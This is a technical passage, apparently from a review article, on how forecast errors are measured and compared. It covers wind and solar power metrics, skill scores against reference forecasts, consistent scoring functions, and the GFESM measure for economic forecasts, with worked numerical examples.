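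Yan and Li (2025) returned to this problem for the IEA programme in *Standardized Error Evaluation and Decoupling Method for Wind Power Forecasting*. They question whether it is fair to judge forecasts by comparing scores from different farms, and argue that each farm has its own accuracy ceiling. In one of their examples, the range containing 95% of the measured outputs was 49 MW wide at wind speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second and 87 MW wide at 6 to 7 metres per second. Even a perfect wind speed forecast would leave the errors caused by this spread.

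Yan and Li try to find the sources of forecast error by giving a model progressively better inputs. They first remove faulty data from the training set. Next they replace the weather forecast with a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations, and then with the wind measured at the farm. Finally they limit how much the power can vary at any one wind speed. They use the drop in error at each step to estimate how much that source contributed, and attribute the remaining error to the forecasting model. The estimates may depend on the order of the steps, but they are more useful to a developer than a normalised MAE, which doesn't show whether to improve the model or buy a better weather forecast.

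### The best measure depends on the use

Madsen and colleagues concede that no measure is best for everyone, because the right one depends on what the user does with the forecast. Messner and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They trained the same simple model in three ways, using hourly output from an Australian wind farm and weather forecasts for 25 to 48 hours ahead. One version minimised squared error, another absolute error, and the third a quantile score, which in this case penalises a forecast that is too high more than twice as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount.

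They trained the models on 10,000 hours and tested them on the next 6,789. The scores are percentages of capacity (for MSE, of capacity squared):

| Version | MSE | MAE | Quantile score | MAE, first 200 hours only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 3.46 | 14.27 | 7.27 | 12.93 |
| Absolute error | 3.46 | 13.54 | 6.61 | 13.97 |
| Quantile score | 4.63 | 15.29 | 5.67 | 15.97 |

Over the full test, each version was best, or tied for best, on the measure it was fitted to minimise. The quantile version had the highest MAE, but its quantile score was 14% lower than the next best version's. A buyer whose costs follow the quantile score would choose the wrong model by comparing MAEs.

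Researchers disagree about which of these measures matches the real costs. Möhrlen and colleagues write that in energy trading the cost of an error is usually proportional to its size, which favours MAE. Messner and colleagues think proportional costs are more common in contracts between forecasting companies and their customers than in energy markets. The quantile score fits better in markets that charge different prices for a surplus and a shortfall. Messner and colleagues found almost no one in wind power whose costs grow with the square of the error. The closest case is a grid operator who pays a higher unit price when more reserve power is needed, and even those costs are neither symmetric nor quadratic. RMSE therefore belongs in the minimum set mainly as a warning of large errors.

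For some uses, all three measures are irrelevant. Messner and colleagues considered a maintenance team that needs an hour in which the turbines produce nothing. The test period had 594 such hours. The version that minimised absolute error forecast zero output only four times and was right once. A crude rule, which forecast zero whenever the predicted wind speed was below 3 metres per second, found 206 of the 594 hours and gave 305 false alarms. The team could use only the crude rule, even though it was wrong more often overall.

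A fixed set of measures is useful even if the best measure depends on the user, because the reader of a published evaluation usually has different costs from its author. A score built around one trader's costs is of little use to anyone else, whereas bias, MAE and RMSE at each horizon give most readers something to start from. Agreeing on the set in advance also prevents authors from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the results. The drawback is that these measures do not by themselves determine the best model. With 48 hourly horizons, they produce 144 numbers per model, and the buyer still has to decide which of them matter.

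### How long the test should be

The last column of the table covers only the first 200 hourly forecasts of the test, about eight days. The squared-error version has the lowest MAE over those hours, although the absolute-error version was better over the full period. Messner and colleagues point out that a company issuing one forecast a day would need more than six months to collect 200.

In another example, they added wind direction to a model and compared it with the old version on a year of past data. The MAE fell from 13.6% to 13.3% of capacity. The new version was better in all six parts of the data, and a Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.002, so the small gain was almost certainly real. They then simulated a live trial with weekly results. The two versions repeatedly swapped rank, and the result remained inconclusive for at least the first ten weeks.

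Möhrlen and colleagues reach a similar minimum trial length from a rule of thumb. Statisticians often ask for 30 independent observations, but the weather on one day resembles the weather for the next three or four, so a trial needs 90 to 120 days. They prefer a full year, which covers every season.

### What later guidance kept and what it added

The IEA guidance keeps bias, normalised MAE and normalised RMSE as the base of any evaluation, but Möhrlen and colleagues advise against relying on averages alone. Their example is a set of forecasts of a ramp, a steep rise or fall in a farm's output. A forecast with the right steepness and duration but the wrong timing has an MAE of 8% of capacity. One with the wrong level has an MAE of 6%, and one with the wrong steepness has an MAE of 5%. The only forecast with the right shape therefore has the highest MAE, though an operator who needs to know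 how fast the power will drop might well prefer it.

They recommend adding histograms, as Madsen and colleagues did, and tables of hits, misses and false alarms for events such as ramps and storm shutdowns. Users can also put their chosen measures in a matrix, weight each by importance and convert the results to a common scale, such as 0 to 100. This suits a single buyer who knows the relative costs, but the weights and scaling then affect which model ranks first, much as the benchmark's scores did in M4.

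Researchers have been slower to adopt even the minimum set. *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* (2022), a review of more than a hundred papers, lists RMSE, MAE and MAPE as frequently used, but normalised MAE and normalised RMSE as only occasionally used, 17 years after the protocol. The reviewers want to make both normalised measures mandatory, preferably with capacity as the divisor, together with a naive forecast and precise information on the horizons. Authors should also state whether they forecast all 24 hours at once or one hour at a time with updates, which typically gives smaller errors. However, the reviewers require only the naive forecast as a reference, so papers could still report the inflated long-range improvements that the blend was meant to prevent.

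Yan and Li list eight measures. For overall accuracy they recommend normalised MAE, normalised RMSE and R², the coefficient of determination. In its usual form, R² is the MSE skill score against the mean of the test data, so it ranks models tested on the same farm, horizon and period in the same order as RMSE. The other five are for users who care about particular risks, and include bias, a version of RMSE that is more sensitive to errors at peak output, and separate rates for large under- and over-forecasts.

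They also include MAPE for its sensitivity to periods of low power, although the 2022 reviewers reject it because its errors become very large when output is near zero. Both points are correct. A user who needs accuracy in light winds could instead calculate the MAE for those hours alone, which gives the same information without dividing by values near zero.

Yan and Li mainly argue that a single average hides a forecast's weak points. Two forecasts can have similar overall accuracy but differ widely on another measure. They also separate stable weather from changing weather. Methods that extrapolate from recent output did better in stable weather than in changing weather, while methods that used weather forecasts did better in changing weather. The methods also differed in how their errors grew with the horizon, so the choice between them can depend on both the horizon and the weather.

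An international standard may eventually settle some of these questions. According to IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection*, a working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) agreed in October 2023 to develop one for renewable-energy forecasts. *Specification for evaluation of renewable energy power forecasting results*, a notice of the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, states that countries already use RMSE, MAE and maximum error but have no unified method, so their results are not comparable. Madsen and colleagues set out to solve much the same problem in 2005. Draxl, Giebel and Möhrlen report in *Annual Report 2025* that some of the IEA's guidelines on evaluating errors are being added to IEC standards, and that work on the new specification continues.

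## Solar power: what to divide the error by, and the case for one skill score

Madsen and colleagues chose installed capacity as the divisor for wind power errors. Solar forecasters never agreed on a divisor, so their percentage errors are hard to compare. Some have since proposed reporting the same skill score in every study.

### Six percentages from one set of errors

Hoff, Perez and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting of Irradiance Model Relative Errors*, listed the ways to turn an MAE or RMSE into a single percentage. They considered three normalising quantities:

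- the mean output
- a weighted mean, in which each hour counts in proportion to its own output, so that sunny hours count most
- the capacity

Dividing each of the two measures by each of the three quantities gives six "percent errors".

They calculated all six by comparing hourly estimates of sunlight at Hanford, California, in 2010 with readings from a ground station. A model had derived the estimates from satellite images. They took 1,000 watts per square metre as the capacity. The same estimates and readings gave percent errors from 1.5% (MAE divided by capacity) to 17.0% (RMSE divided by the mean).

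Hoff and colleagues limited their advice to comparing models at one site, where the choice of divisor doesn't affect the ranking. But readers also use percentage errors to compare plants, and there the choice of divisor can reverse the ranking.

Suppose a desert plant and a coastal plant each have a capacity of 100 MW. Averaged over all 24 hours, the desert plant produces 20 MW and its forecasts have an MAE of 6 MW, while the coastal plant produces 12 MW and its forecasts have an MAE of 4.8 MW.

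| Plant | MAE | MAE / capacity | MAE / mean output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desert | 6 MW | 6% | 30% |
| Coastal | 4.8 MW | 4.8% | 40% |

The coastal forecasts look better as a share of capacity and worse as a share of mean output. Both percentages are correct, but they correspond to different costs. If each megawatt-hour of error costs $10, the desert plant pays about $526,000 a year and the coastal plant about $420,000, so the coastal plant is less trouble for a grid operator who has to cover the errors of both. But the desert plant sells more electricity, so its errors cost $3 per megawatt-hour sold, against $4 at the coastal plant. An owner who wants to know what share of revenue goes on forecast errors should divide by mean output.

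### Night hours

Solar forecasters also have to decide whether to count night hours, when every forecast is exactly right. Counting them adds no error, so if half the hours of the year are dark, it halves the MAE and the mean output and divides the RMSE by √2. Hoff and colleagues worked out the effect on each of the six percentages. They also graded each percentage from 0 to 2 on five qualities: how widely accepted it is, how simple it is, and how well it withstands night hours, the choice of cut-off for night, and outliers.

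| Percent error | Change when night hours are included | Grade out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE / mean | +41% | 4 |
| RMSE / weighted mean | −29% | 3 |
| RMSE / capacity | −29% | 6 |
| MAE / mean | none | 7 |
| MAE / weighted mean | −50% | 3 |
| MAE / capacity | −50% | 5 |

Counting only daylight hours doesn't change MAE divided by mean output, because the number of hours cancels out. In the example, it doubles the desert plant's MAE to 12 MW and its mean output to 40 MW, so the ratio is still 30%. MAE as a share of capacity does change, rising from 6% to 12% for the desert plant and from 4.8% to 9.6% for the coastal plant. So if the desert forecaster counts all hours and the coastal forecaster counts only daylight, the desert plant has the lower error even as a share of capacity, at 6% compared with 9.6%.

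Leaving out night hours requires a definition of night, and Hoff and colleagues found no precise one in use. An author could drop hours with no sunlight, hours below 1 watt per square metre, or hours below some higher cut-off. At Hanford, the hours below 250 watts per square metre supplied only 8% of the year's solar energy, so an author could justify dropping many of them, which would change the score considerably.

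### Capacity or mean output

Hoff and colleagues recommended MAE divided by mean output because it is simple and was the only one of the six measures that night hours did not affect. Their second choice was RMSE divided by capacity, which the wind industry had already adopted. They called the grades subjective, and the result was close. Without the grade for night hours, MAE over the mean, RMSE over capacity and MAE over capacity would tie at 5 points each, so an author who always excludes night hours by a stated rule has much less reason to prefer dividing by the mean.

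The main practical argument for dividing by capacity is that it is a fixed property of the plant. Mean output changes with the weather, so the same MAE is a larger percentage of mean output after an unusually cloudy year. The online evaluation platform behind Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics* divides all errors in power by capacity. It also lets users set a "deadband" within which errors count as zero, a choice that readers of a published score can easily miss. With a deadband of 5%, a forecast of 52 MW counts as having no error if the output was 50 MW.

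Whatever the error is divided by, it still depends on how hard the forecasting task is. For 90 winter days in Ajaccio, Corsica, the one-step naive forecast had an RMSE between 4.7% and 28.8% of mean sunlight, depending on the time step, which ranged from five minutes to a day. Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues (2025) use this example in *NICEk Metrics* to show that a normalised RMSE alone doesn't indicate how good a forecast is.

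### Six base measures, two of them economic

Like the wind protocol, the US technical note *Metrics for Evaluation of Solar Energy Forecasts* (Jensen, Fowler Smith and colleagues, 2016) proposes a small set of measures, with six as a base. Four are statistical: MAE, RMSE, the distribution of the errors, and categorical statistics, which count how often a forecast correctly predicts an event such as a sudden drop in output. The other two estimate the economic value to users of a more accurate forecast.

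Solar Forecast Arbiter describes two ways to estimate such a value. The simpler one multiplies the error by a price, which can depend on the time of day or the size of the error. The more thorough one simulates running the whole power system with each forecast and compares the costs. This can capture effects such as starting fewer backup generators, but it needs data and expertise that forecasters may not have.

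When the price of an error varies over the day, MAE and RMSE may not reflect a forecast's economic value. Suppose an error costs $10 per megawatt-hour before 4 p.m. and $50 afterwards, and the sun shines from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Forecast P is wrong by 3 MW in each of the 12 hours. Forecast Q is wrong by 4 MW in the nine hours before 4 p.m. and exact in the last three. Both have a daytime MAE of 3 MW, and Q has the higher RMSE, 3.46 MW against 3. But Q's errors cost $360, compared with $720 for P's.

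The prices are hard to find. Solar Forecast Arbiter leaves users to supply their own, so two plants with identical forecasts can get different values. The value also depends on the reference forecast, which should match the one the operator currently uses. Economic measures are probably the best guide for one buyer but are much less suitable for comparing published studies.

### The proposal for a universal skill score

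*Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2020) recommends a single score for comparing studies, the RMSE skill score against the best blend of the naive and mean forecasts. Its highlights call for authors to report this score universally. The paper has 33 authors, including three who had worked with Hoff on the six percentages.

Dazhi Yang, the lead author, had argued for the blend as a standard a year earlier. In AIP Publishing's *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019), he complained that in solar forecasting "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible". Researchers tested their models at different places, over different periods and against different references, so nobody could compare their claims.

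Two researchers with the same data get the same reference from the blend, because its RMSE depends only on the observations. By the formula in the second section, its RMSE at horizon h is σ√(1 − γ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the observations and γ is the correlation between observations h steps apart. With σ = 20 MW and γ = 0.6, the blend has an RMSE of 16 MW, so a model with an RMSE of 12 MW has a skill of 25%. Dividing both RMSEs by capacity or mean output would not change the skill, because the divisor cancels out.

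Yang, who proposed the blend as the standard, found that the best reference depends on the purpose. In his tests at 66 measuring stations on all seven continents, the blend was best for judging whether forecasts are reliable. For judging how well they distinguish one weather situation from another, he preferred a version of the naive forecast that follows the hourly changes in the weather.

### How much the reference and the place still matter

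Solar forecasting papers had used so many different reference forecasts that their results were difficult to combine. Nguyen and Müsgens (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, read 320 papers in full and had to drop 96 because they didn't report a skill score based on RMSE and one of three common reference forecasts. After other exclusions, 4,687 skill scores from 188 papers remained.

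The three references were the naive forecast, the blend, and "smart persistence", which adjusts the naive forecast for the position of the sun. Smart persistence assumes that the sky will stay as cloudy as it is now. Suppose sunlight at 10 a.m. is 420 watts per square metre, which is 0.7 of the 600 that a cloudless sky would have given. If a cloudless sky would give 800 at noon, smart persistence forecasts 0.7 × 800 = 560 for noon, whereas the naive forecast is 420.

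Nguyen and Müsgens used a regression to separate the effect of the reference from those of the model, the inputs, the climate and other factors. Compared with skill scores against the blend, scores against the other two references were higher by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Horizon | Against the naive forecast | Against smart persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 hour | 15.9 | 10.7 |
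| 1 to 6 hours | 51.5 | 27.3 |
| Over 6 hours | 10.7 | 9.0 |

These averages come from different studies rather than from the same forecasts scored three times, so they show the effect only roughly. Still, a model with a reported skill of 50% against the naive forecast three hours ahead may be no better than the blend. The gap is probably widest one to six hours ahead, because the naive forecast ignores how far the sun moves in that time.

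Using the same reference forecast doesn't make skill scores comparable across horizons or places, and Yang and colleagues claimed they were comparable only "with appropriate caveats". In Nguyen and Müsgens's meta-analysis, skill rose with the horizon up to about 345 minutes and then fell. It rose because the reference forecasts got worse faster than the models' forecasts, as the naive forecast did in the AR(1) example. Nguyen and Müsgens therefore analysed forecasts for the next hour, the next few hours and the next day separately.

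Skill scores also varied with climate. Up to one hour ahead, they were 8 points higher in snowy climates and 20 points lower in polar climates than in warm temperate ones. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that the weather in some climates is harder to forecast, which raises the models' RMSE but raises the reference's even more. A model can therefore have both a larger error and a higher skill score in one place than in another.

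Nguyen and Müsgens also define the mean in the blend as the average over the whole sample, which makes the blend slightly harder to beat than it would be in real use.

### The joint distribution beside the score

Yang and colleagues wanted other analysis alongside the skill score. They recommended a framework by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler that starts from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which is how often each forecast value occurred together with each observed value. This distribution contains everything relevant to judging the forecasts except their order in time.

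One use of the record is to take all hours with a forecast of 50 MW and check whether the output averaged 50 MW. Another is to take all hours with an output of 50 MW and check what the forecasts were. Two models with the same RMSE can differ greatly on such checks. The formula behind this, which Solar Forecast Arbiter also gives, splits the MSE into parts:

MSE = bias² + σ_F² + σ² − 2rσ_Fσ

Here σ_F is the standard deviation of the forecasts and r is their correlation with the observations. Suppose again that σ is 20 MW. A smoothed forecast with no bias, a standard deviation of 16 MW and a correlation of 0.8 has an MSE of 256 + 400 − 512 = 144, so its RMSE is 12 MW. A shifted forecast that is always exactly 12 MW too high has the same RMSE. Both have a skill of 25% against the blend, but subtracting 12 MW makes the shifted forecast perfect, while no such simple correction improves the smoothed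 one.

### Gneiting's case for one matching measure

Gneiting's argument for using a single measure applies beyond solar power. It starts from the ambiguity of asking for "a forecast". One forecaster may report a mean, another a median, and a third a high quantile because running short is expensive. Comparing them on any one measure then partly tests who guessed which measure would be used.

His two remedies are to announce the measure, or to name a target such as the mean and use a measure "consistent" with it, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected score than the target itself. Either way, one measure is enough. Adding MAE to a contest for forecasts of the mean would only penalise forecasters for following instructions.

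In his simulation of a volatile asset, a forecaster who knew the process and was told which measure would be used had the lowest error, or tied for it, on all four measures. But announcing a measure doesn't make it sensible, since the best strategy for percentage error was to forecast almost zero every day.

Some targets have no consistent measure at all. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, which banks use widely. For others there are infinitely many. Any measure of the following form is consistent with the mean, if φ is a strictly convex function (one that curves upwards):

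Loss = φ(outcome) − φ(forecast) − φ′(forecast) × (outcome − forecast)

With φ(x) = x², this is the squared error. With φ(x) = −log x, it is outcome/forecast − log(outcome/forecast) − 1, which economists call QLIKE and use to evaluate volatility forecasts. Measures in this family can rank the same forecasters differently, so naming the target is not enough to determine which measure to use.

### Patton's reply

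Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that two error measures consistent with the same target are guaranteed to rank two forecasters in the same order only if the forecasters' models are correct, the models contain no estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the measures can rank the forecasters differently, even with unlimited test data.

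A small example shows how. Suppose a solar plant produces 10 MW on average on overcast days and 100 MW on clear days, and each kind of day is equally common. Ana forecasts 10 MW for overcast days and 85 MW for clear ones. Ben forecasts 20 MW and 100 MW. Their extra loss, compared with a forecaster who reports the true means, is:

| Forecaster | Squared error | QLIKE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 112.5 | 0.007 |
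| Ben | 50 | 0.097 |

Ben is better on squared error, because his mistake is 10 MW and Ana's is 15 MW. Ana is better on QLIKE, which depends on ratios, because Ben's forecast for overcast days is twice the true mean. A forecaster who reported the true means would score better than both of them on either measure.

Patton's own examples are more realistic. In one, a monthly series depends on its last five values, and two models estimate their coefficients from the latest 36 months. One model uses all five values and the other uses only two. The five-value model has the right form, but it has to estimate more coefficients from the same small amount of data. It does better on squared error and similar measures, but the two-value model does better on measures that give much more weight to errors at very high or very low values.

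When two forecasters have different information, changing the error measure can reverse their ranking, even if both use what they know perfectly. In another of Patton's simulations, one forecaster knows about a regular small fluctuation and the other about a rare crisis that lowers the outcome by 5. By my calculation from his figures, the second has the lower MSE, 2.00 against 2.19. A consistent measure that puts enough extra weight on errors at high values reverses the order, because the crisis affects only low values.

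The same happened with real forecasts of American inflation. On squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff beat a survey of professional forecasters, which beat a survey of consumers. The rankings switched when Patton used measures that penalise over-forecasts or under-forecasts more heavily but are still consistent with the mean.

He concludes that organisers should announce the exact measure, since naming the target is not enough. Gneiting's first remedy therefore still holds, but the second no longer offers the same reassurance. Theorists still accept the result. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) restates it and extends the analysis to forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as the mix of fuels in a power supply. The choice between consistent measures is a separate question, which *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring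 Functions* (2017) lists among the open issues in the theory.

Patton's result also applies to MAE and RMSE. If a quantity has a symmetric distribution, its mean and median coincide, so either measure is safe to use in the limit of unlimited data, provided the three conditions hold. Real forecasting models almost never meet those conditions.

For solar power, this supports using one announced measure within a study or contest. It doesn't show that the measure should be RMSE, or that all studies should use the same one.

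### Forecasts tuned for MAE

Yang later pointed out this weakness in his own proposal. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, argue that requiring the RMSE skill score everywhere is unfair to authors who tuned their forecasts for another measure. They note that regional grids in China use four different penalty schemes for solar forecast errors, which in effect set four different targets.

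The data came from 32,400 versions of a physical model that converts weather forecasts into solar output. Each version forecast a full year, one day ahead, in 15-minute steps. No version had both the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE. The version with the lowest RMSE had a skill score of 36.13%, and the one with the lowest MAE had 33.65%. The gap between them is more than a quarter of the full range of skill scores, since the worst version had 27.26%.

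Reporting an MAE skill score instead would be awkward, because skill scores from different measures aren't comparable and the blend is itself tuned for squared error. Mayer and Yang propose a "potential" skill score, which is the RMSE skill that a forecast would have after the best linear correction, meaning the best choice of a constant to add and a factor to multiply by. It needs only two correlations:

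Potential skill = 1 − √((1 − r²) / (1 − γ²))

On this score the version tuned for MAE has 36.07% and the one tuned for squared error has 36.42%, which is almost equal. Forecasts tuned for MAE can thus have a high potential RMSE skill score, but their actual score stays lower.

The two forecasts in the example above, along with a "full-range" forecast whose standard deviation matches that of the observations, show what the potential score hides:

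| Forecast | Bias | Standard deviation | Correlation | RMSE | Skill | Potential skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothed | 0 | 16 MW | 0.8 | 12.0 MW | 25% | 25% |
| Full-range | 0 | 20 MW | 0.8 | 12.6 MW | 21% | 25% |
| Shifted | +12 MW | 20 MW | 1.0 | 12.0 MW | 25% | 100% |

The smoothed and full-range forecasts contain the same information about the output, and they get the same potential score. But the shifted forecast gets a perfect score while being 12 MW too high in every hour, and a trader who used it as issued would lose money. Mayer and Yang acknowledge that the score measures only what a forecast could achieve after correction. The best correction is known only after the test, so a real user's corrected forecast would probably score somewhat lower.

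The potential score is therefore useful for judging a forecasting method whose output someone will recalibrate, but it does not replace the actual MAE or RMSE of the forecasts a user receives. Mayer and Yang also warn against using it when the target is far from the mean or median, such as a low quantile.

Another option they discuss is to avoid choosing a target by issuing a whole probability distribution and scoring all of it with the CRPS. A user can then derive a mean, a median or any quantile from the distribution. The CRPS doesn't settle how to rank single-valued forecasts either, because a distribution with a lower CRPS doesn't always produce a mean with a lower MSE or a median with a lower MAE.

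### NICEk, a combined measure

*NICEk Metrics* also objects that researchers normalise errors differently and use reference forecasts that depend on outside models. Smart persistence, for instance, needs a model of sunlight under a cloudless sky, and there are several. Voyant, Despotovic and their co-authors wanted a score that needs only the measured data.

They divide a model's error by that of the naive forecast at the same horizon, in three versions:

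- NICE¹ = MAE of the model / MAE of the naive forecast
- NICE² = RMSE of the model / RMSE of the naive forecast
- NICE³ = the same ratio with cubed absolute errors and a cube root

The combined score is the average of the three. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is as good as the naive forecast. NICE² is one minus the RMSE skill score against the naive forecast, so a skill score of 25% means a NICE² of 0.75.

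Voyant and colleagues tested the scores on 100 simulated series and on half-hourly sunlight from 68 Spanish weather stations between 2017 and 2020. For each station they calculated the scores of several models, including a fast-trained neural network and an autoregression. They then tested whether the distribution of scores across stations differed between two models. The table gives the median scores of the neural network and the autoregression, in that order, with the p-value of the difference in brackets:

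| Horizon | Combined NICE | Normalised RMSE | Normalised MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 0.75, 0.77 (<0.001) | 0.19, 0.19 (0.059) | 0.11, 0.12 (0.093) |
| 1 hour | 0.61, 0.64 (<0.001) | 0.24, 0.25 (0.007) | 0.15, 0.16 (0.013) |
| 3 hours | 0.37, 0.40 (<0.001) | 0.31, 0.33 (<0.001) | 0.21, 0.23 (0.001) |
| 6 hours | 0.29, 0.31 (0.004) | 0.35, 0.37 (0.002) | 0.24, 0.25 (0.698) |

Voyant and colleagues conclude that the combined score separates models better than the usual measures. It does so at 30 minutes, and it does better than MAE at the longest horizons. But the difference between models was also significant under normalised RMSE at 11 of the 12 horizons tested, and at five and a half and six hours normalised RMSE gave a lower p-value than the combined score. No measure gave the autoregression a lower median at any horizon, so the new score didn't change which model looked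 better.

Part of NICE²'s advantage over RMSE comes from the test. Some stations are much harder to forecast than others, which spreads out the RMSEs and hides a small difference between models. Dividing by the naive forecast's error removes some of that spread. Comparing the two models station by station would remove it too, without a new measure. At any one station both models have the same divisor, so NICE² and RMSE always rank them in the same order.

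The scores also move in opposite directions as the horizon lengthens. Between 30 minutes and six hours, the neural network's normalised RMSE rises from 0.19 to 0.35, while its combined score falls from 0.75 to 0.29. A lower combined score is better, although Voyant and colleagues describe this fall as a loss of accuracy. The score improves only because the naive forecast gets much worse. Six hours ahead, the naive forecast predicts the afternoon's sunlight from the morning's. The meta-analysis found the largest inflation of skill scores at these horizons.

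Gneiting's test raises another problem. For the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 from the first section, the best constant forecast is 0 under absolute error, 2 under squared error and about 3.1 under cubed error. The average of the three ratios is lowest at a point between these values that also depends on the naive forecast's errors. An organiser could announce the combined score in advance, but a forecaster would find it hard to say what the best forecast means.

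Voyant and colleagues weighted the three ratios equally to stay neutral, but suggest giving NICE³ more weight where large errors are dangerous, as in running a grid. Two studies using different weights would then get different combined scores for the same forecasts. The three ratios may be more informative if reported separately, since a model with a low NICE¹ and a high NICE³ is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. Proposing the combined score as a single standard adds another measure to the list and brings back the naive reference that Yang and colleagues had tried to replace.

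## Economic forecasts: rankings that differ between levels and growth rates

Economists can score a GDP forecast on the level of GDP at some future date or on its growth from one quarter to the next. Clements and Hendry (1993) showed in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* that this choice can change which model has the lower MSE, even though anyone who knows the latest level can turn one forecast into the other. One method may have the lowest MSE on levels, another on changes, and a third on combinations of variables.

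### One model, two ways of writing it

In the AR(1) model from the second section, next quarter's value is 0.9 times this quarter's value plus a random shock. Subtracting this quarter's value from both sides gives a model of the change, which is −0.1 times this quarter's value plus the same shock. If the latest value is 10, the first version predicts 9 and the second predicts a fall of 1, so the forecasts and their one-step errors are the same.

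Even at one step, some measures differ between levels and changes. Hendry (2008) notes in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* that R² differs although the MSE does not. In the AR(1), R² is 0.81 for the level and 0.05 for the change, the same as the one-step skill scores in the second section. The mean change is zero, so forecasting the mean change is the same as making the naive forecast of the level.

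In Hendry's example, the change in the logarithm of a share price may be unpredictable, but the level is easy to predict because today's price is a good guide to tomorrow's. If "forecastable" means that a method can beat the historical mean, the same series can be forecastable in levels but not in changes.

### A two-quarter example

Let growth be the change in the logarithm of GDP. For small changes this is almost the same as percentage growth, and it adds up exactly over several quarters. The error in the level after two quarters is then the sum of the two growth errors, so for unbiased forecasts:

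Variance of the level error = variance of error 1 + variance of error 2 + 2 × covariance

Model A's growth errors have a variance of 1 in each quarter and are uncorrelated between quarters. Model B's have a variance of 1.2 and a correlation of −0.5, so their covariance is −0.6.

| MSE | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in quarter 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Growth in quarter 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Level after quarter 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
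| Level after quarter 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

A is better on growth in both quarters, but B is better on the level after two quarters, with an RMSE of 1.10 against 1.41 for A, because B's errors partly cancel. This can happen when a model gets the timing wrong. If it forecasts a large aircraft order for the first quarter and the order arrives in the second, its growth forecast is too high and then too low, but its level forecast is right after the second quarter. B would have the lower two-quarter MSE on levels if the correlation between its errors in the two quarters were anywhere below −0.17.

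The ranking also differs between growth and levels under MAE. If the errors are normal, A has the lower MAE on second-quarter growth (0.80 against 0.87) and B has the lower MAE on the two-quarter level (0.87 against 1.13). The same happens when MSE is averaged over the two horizons, with A lower on growth (1 against 1.2) and B lower on levels (1.2 against 1.5).

When models forecast several variables, their rankings can switch even one step ahead. Suppose two models forecast household income and consumption. The first has uncorrelated errors with a variance of 1 for each variable, and the second has errors with a variance of 1.2 for each and a correlation of +0.5. The first model is better on both variables, but the second is better on saving (income minus consumption), where its error variance is 1.2 and the first model's is 2.

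Combinations like this matter in economics because many series wander without limit, while some pairs, such as income and consumption, tend to stay close together and are called cointegrated. Cointegration is a central subject of Hendry's *Looking Back to 1991 Economic Forecasting* (2026), which revisits his 1991 report for the British Parliament. Clements and Hendry found that the most accurate method for forecasting cointegrated series can differ depending on whether the forecaster scores the levels, the changes or the gap between the series.

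### A determinant over all the horizons

Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that gives the same answer for levels and changes, the generalised forecast-error second moment (GFESM). It starts with a table that has one row and one column for every horizon. The diagonal holds the MSE at each horizon, and the other cells hold the average product of the errors at two different horizons. GFESM is the determinant of this table. For two horizons it is the product of the two MSEs minus the square of the average product of the errors:

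| Model | GFESM from growth errors | GFESM from level errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 × 1 − 0² = 1 | 1 × 2 − 1² = 1 |
| B | 1.2 × 1.2 − 0.6² = 1.08 | 1.2 × 1.2 − 0.6² = 1.08 |

A has the lower GFESM whichever errors the forecaster uses. To see why, write Φ for the table of growth errors and M for the matrix that turns growth errors into level errors. M has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), because the first level error is the first growth error and the second level error is the sum of both. The table for levels is MΦM′, where M′ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants:

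|MΦM′| = |M|² × |Φ|

The determinant of M is 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, so GFESM doesn't change. The same argument works for any number of horizons, and for several variables if the table has a row and a column for each combination of variable and horizon.

Hendry and Martinez (2016) show in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations* that changing units multiplies every model's GFESM by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking. A forecaster can therefore use GFESM to combine inflation in percentage points with employment in thousands, whereas if their MSEs were added, the employment errors would determine the ranking.

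The table has to include every horizon up to the last one. Hendry points out that a determinant calculated at the final horizon alone can still rank models differently for levels and for changes. With one variable, that determinant is the MSE.

### What a low GFESM means

For two horizons, GFESM equals the one-step MSE times the part of the two-step MSE that the one-step error cannot predict. For B, GFESM is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. The first quarter's error is the same for growth and for the level, so the part it cannot predict is the same too.

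Large errors can produce a low GFESM if each can be predicted from the one before. Suppose model C's growth forecasts are too high by 3 on average, with uncorrelated random errors of variance 1 around that average, while model D's forecasts are unbiased, with uncorrelated errors of variance 5.

| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSE, growth in each quarter | 10 | 5 |
| MSE, level after two quarters | 38 | 10 |
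| GFESM | 19 | 25 |

C has the lower GFESM, although its MSE is twice D's on growth and nearly four times D's on the level. A forecaster who noticed the bias could remove it, but a user who has to act on the original forecasts would be much better off with D. In *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy*, Martinez (2019) found the same weakness in simulations, where tests that use these correlations were less able to detect differences in bias.

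In the AR(1) example, the RMSE of the best forecast rises from 1 to 2.29 as the horizon lengthens, but its GFESM stays at 1 however many horizons the table covers. This is because each new horizon adds only one new shock with a variance of 1.

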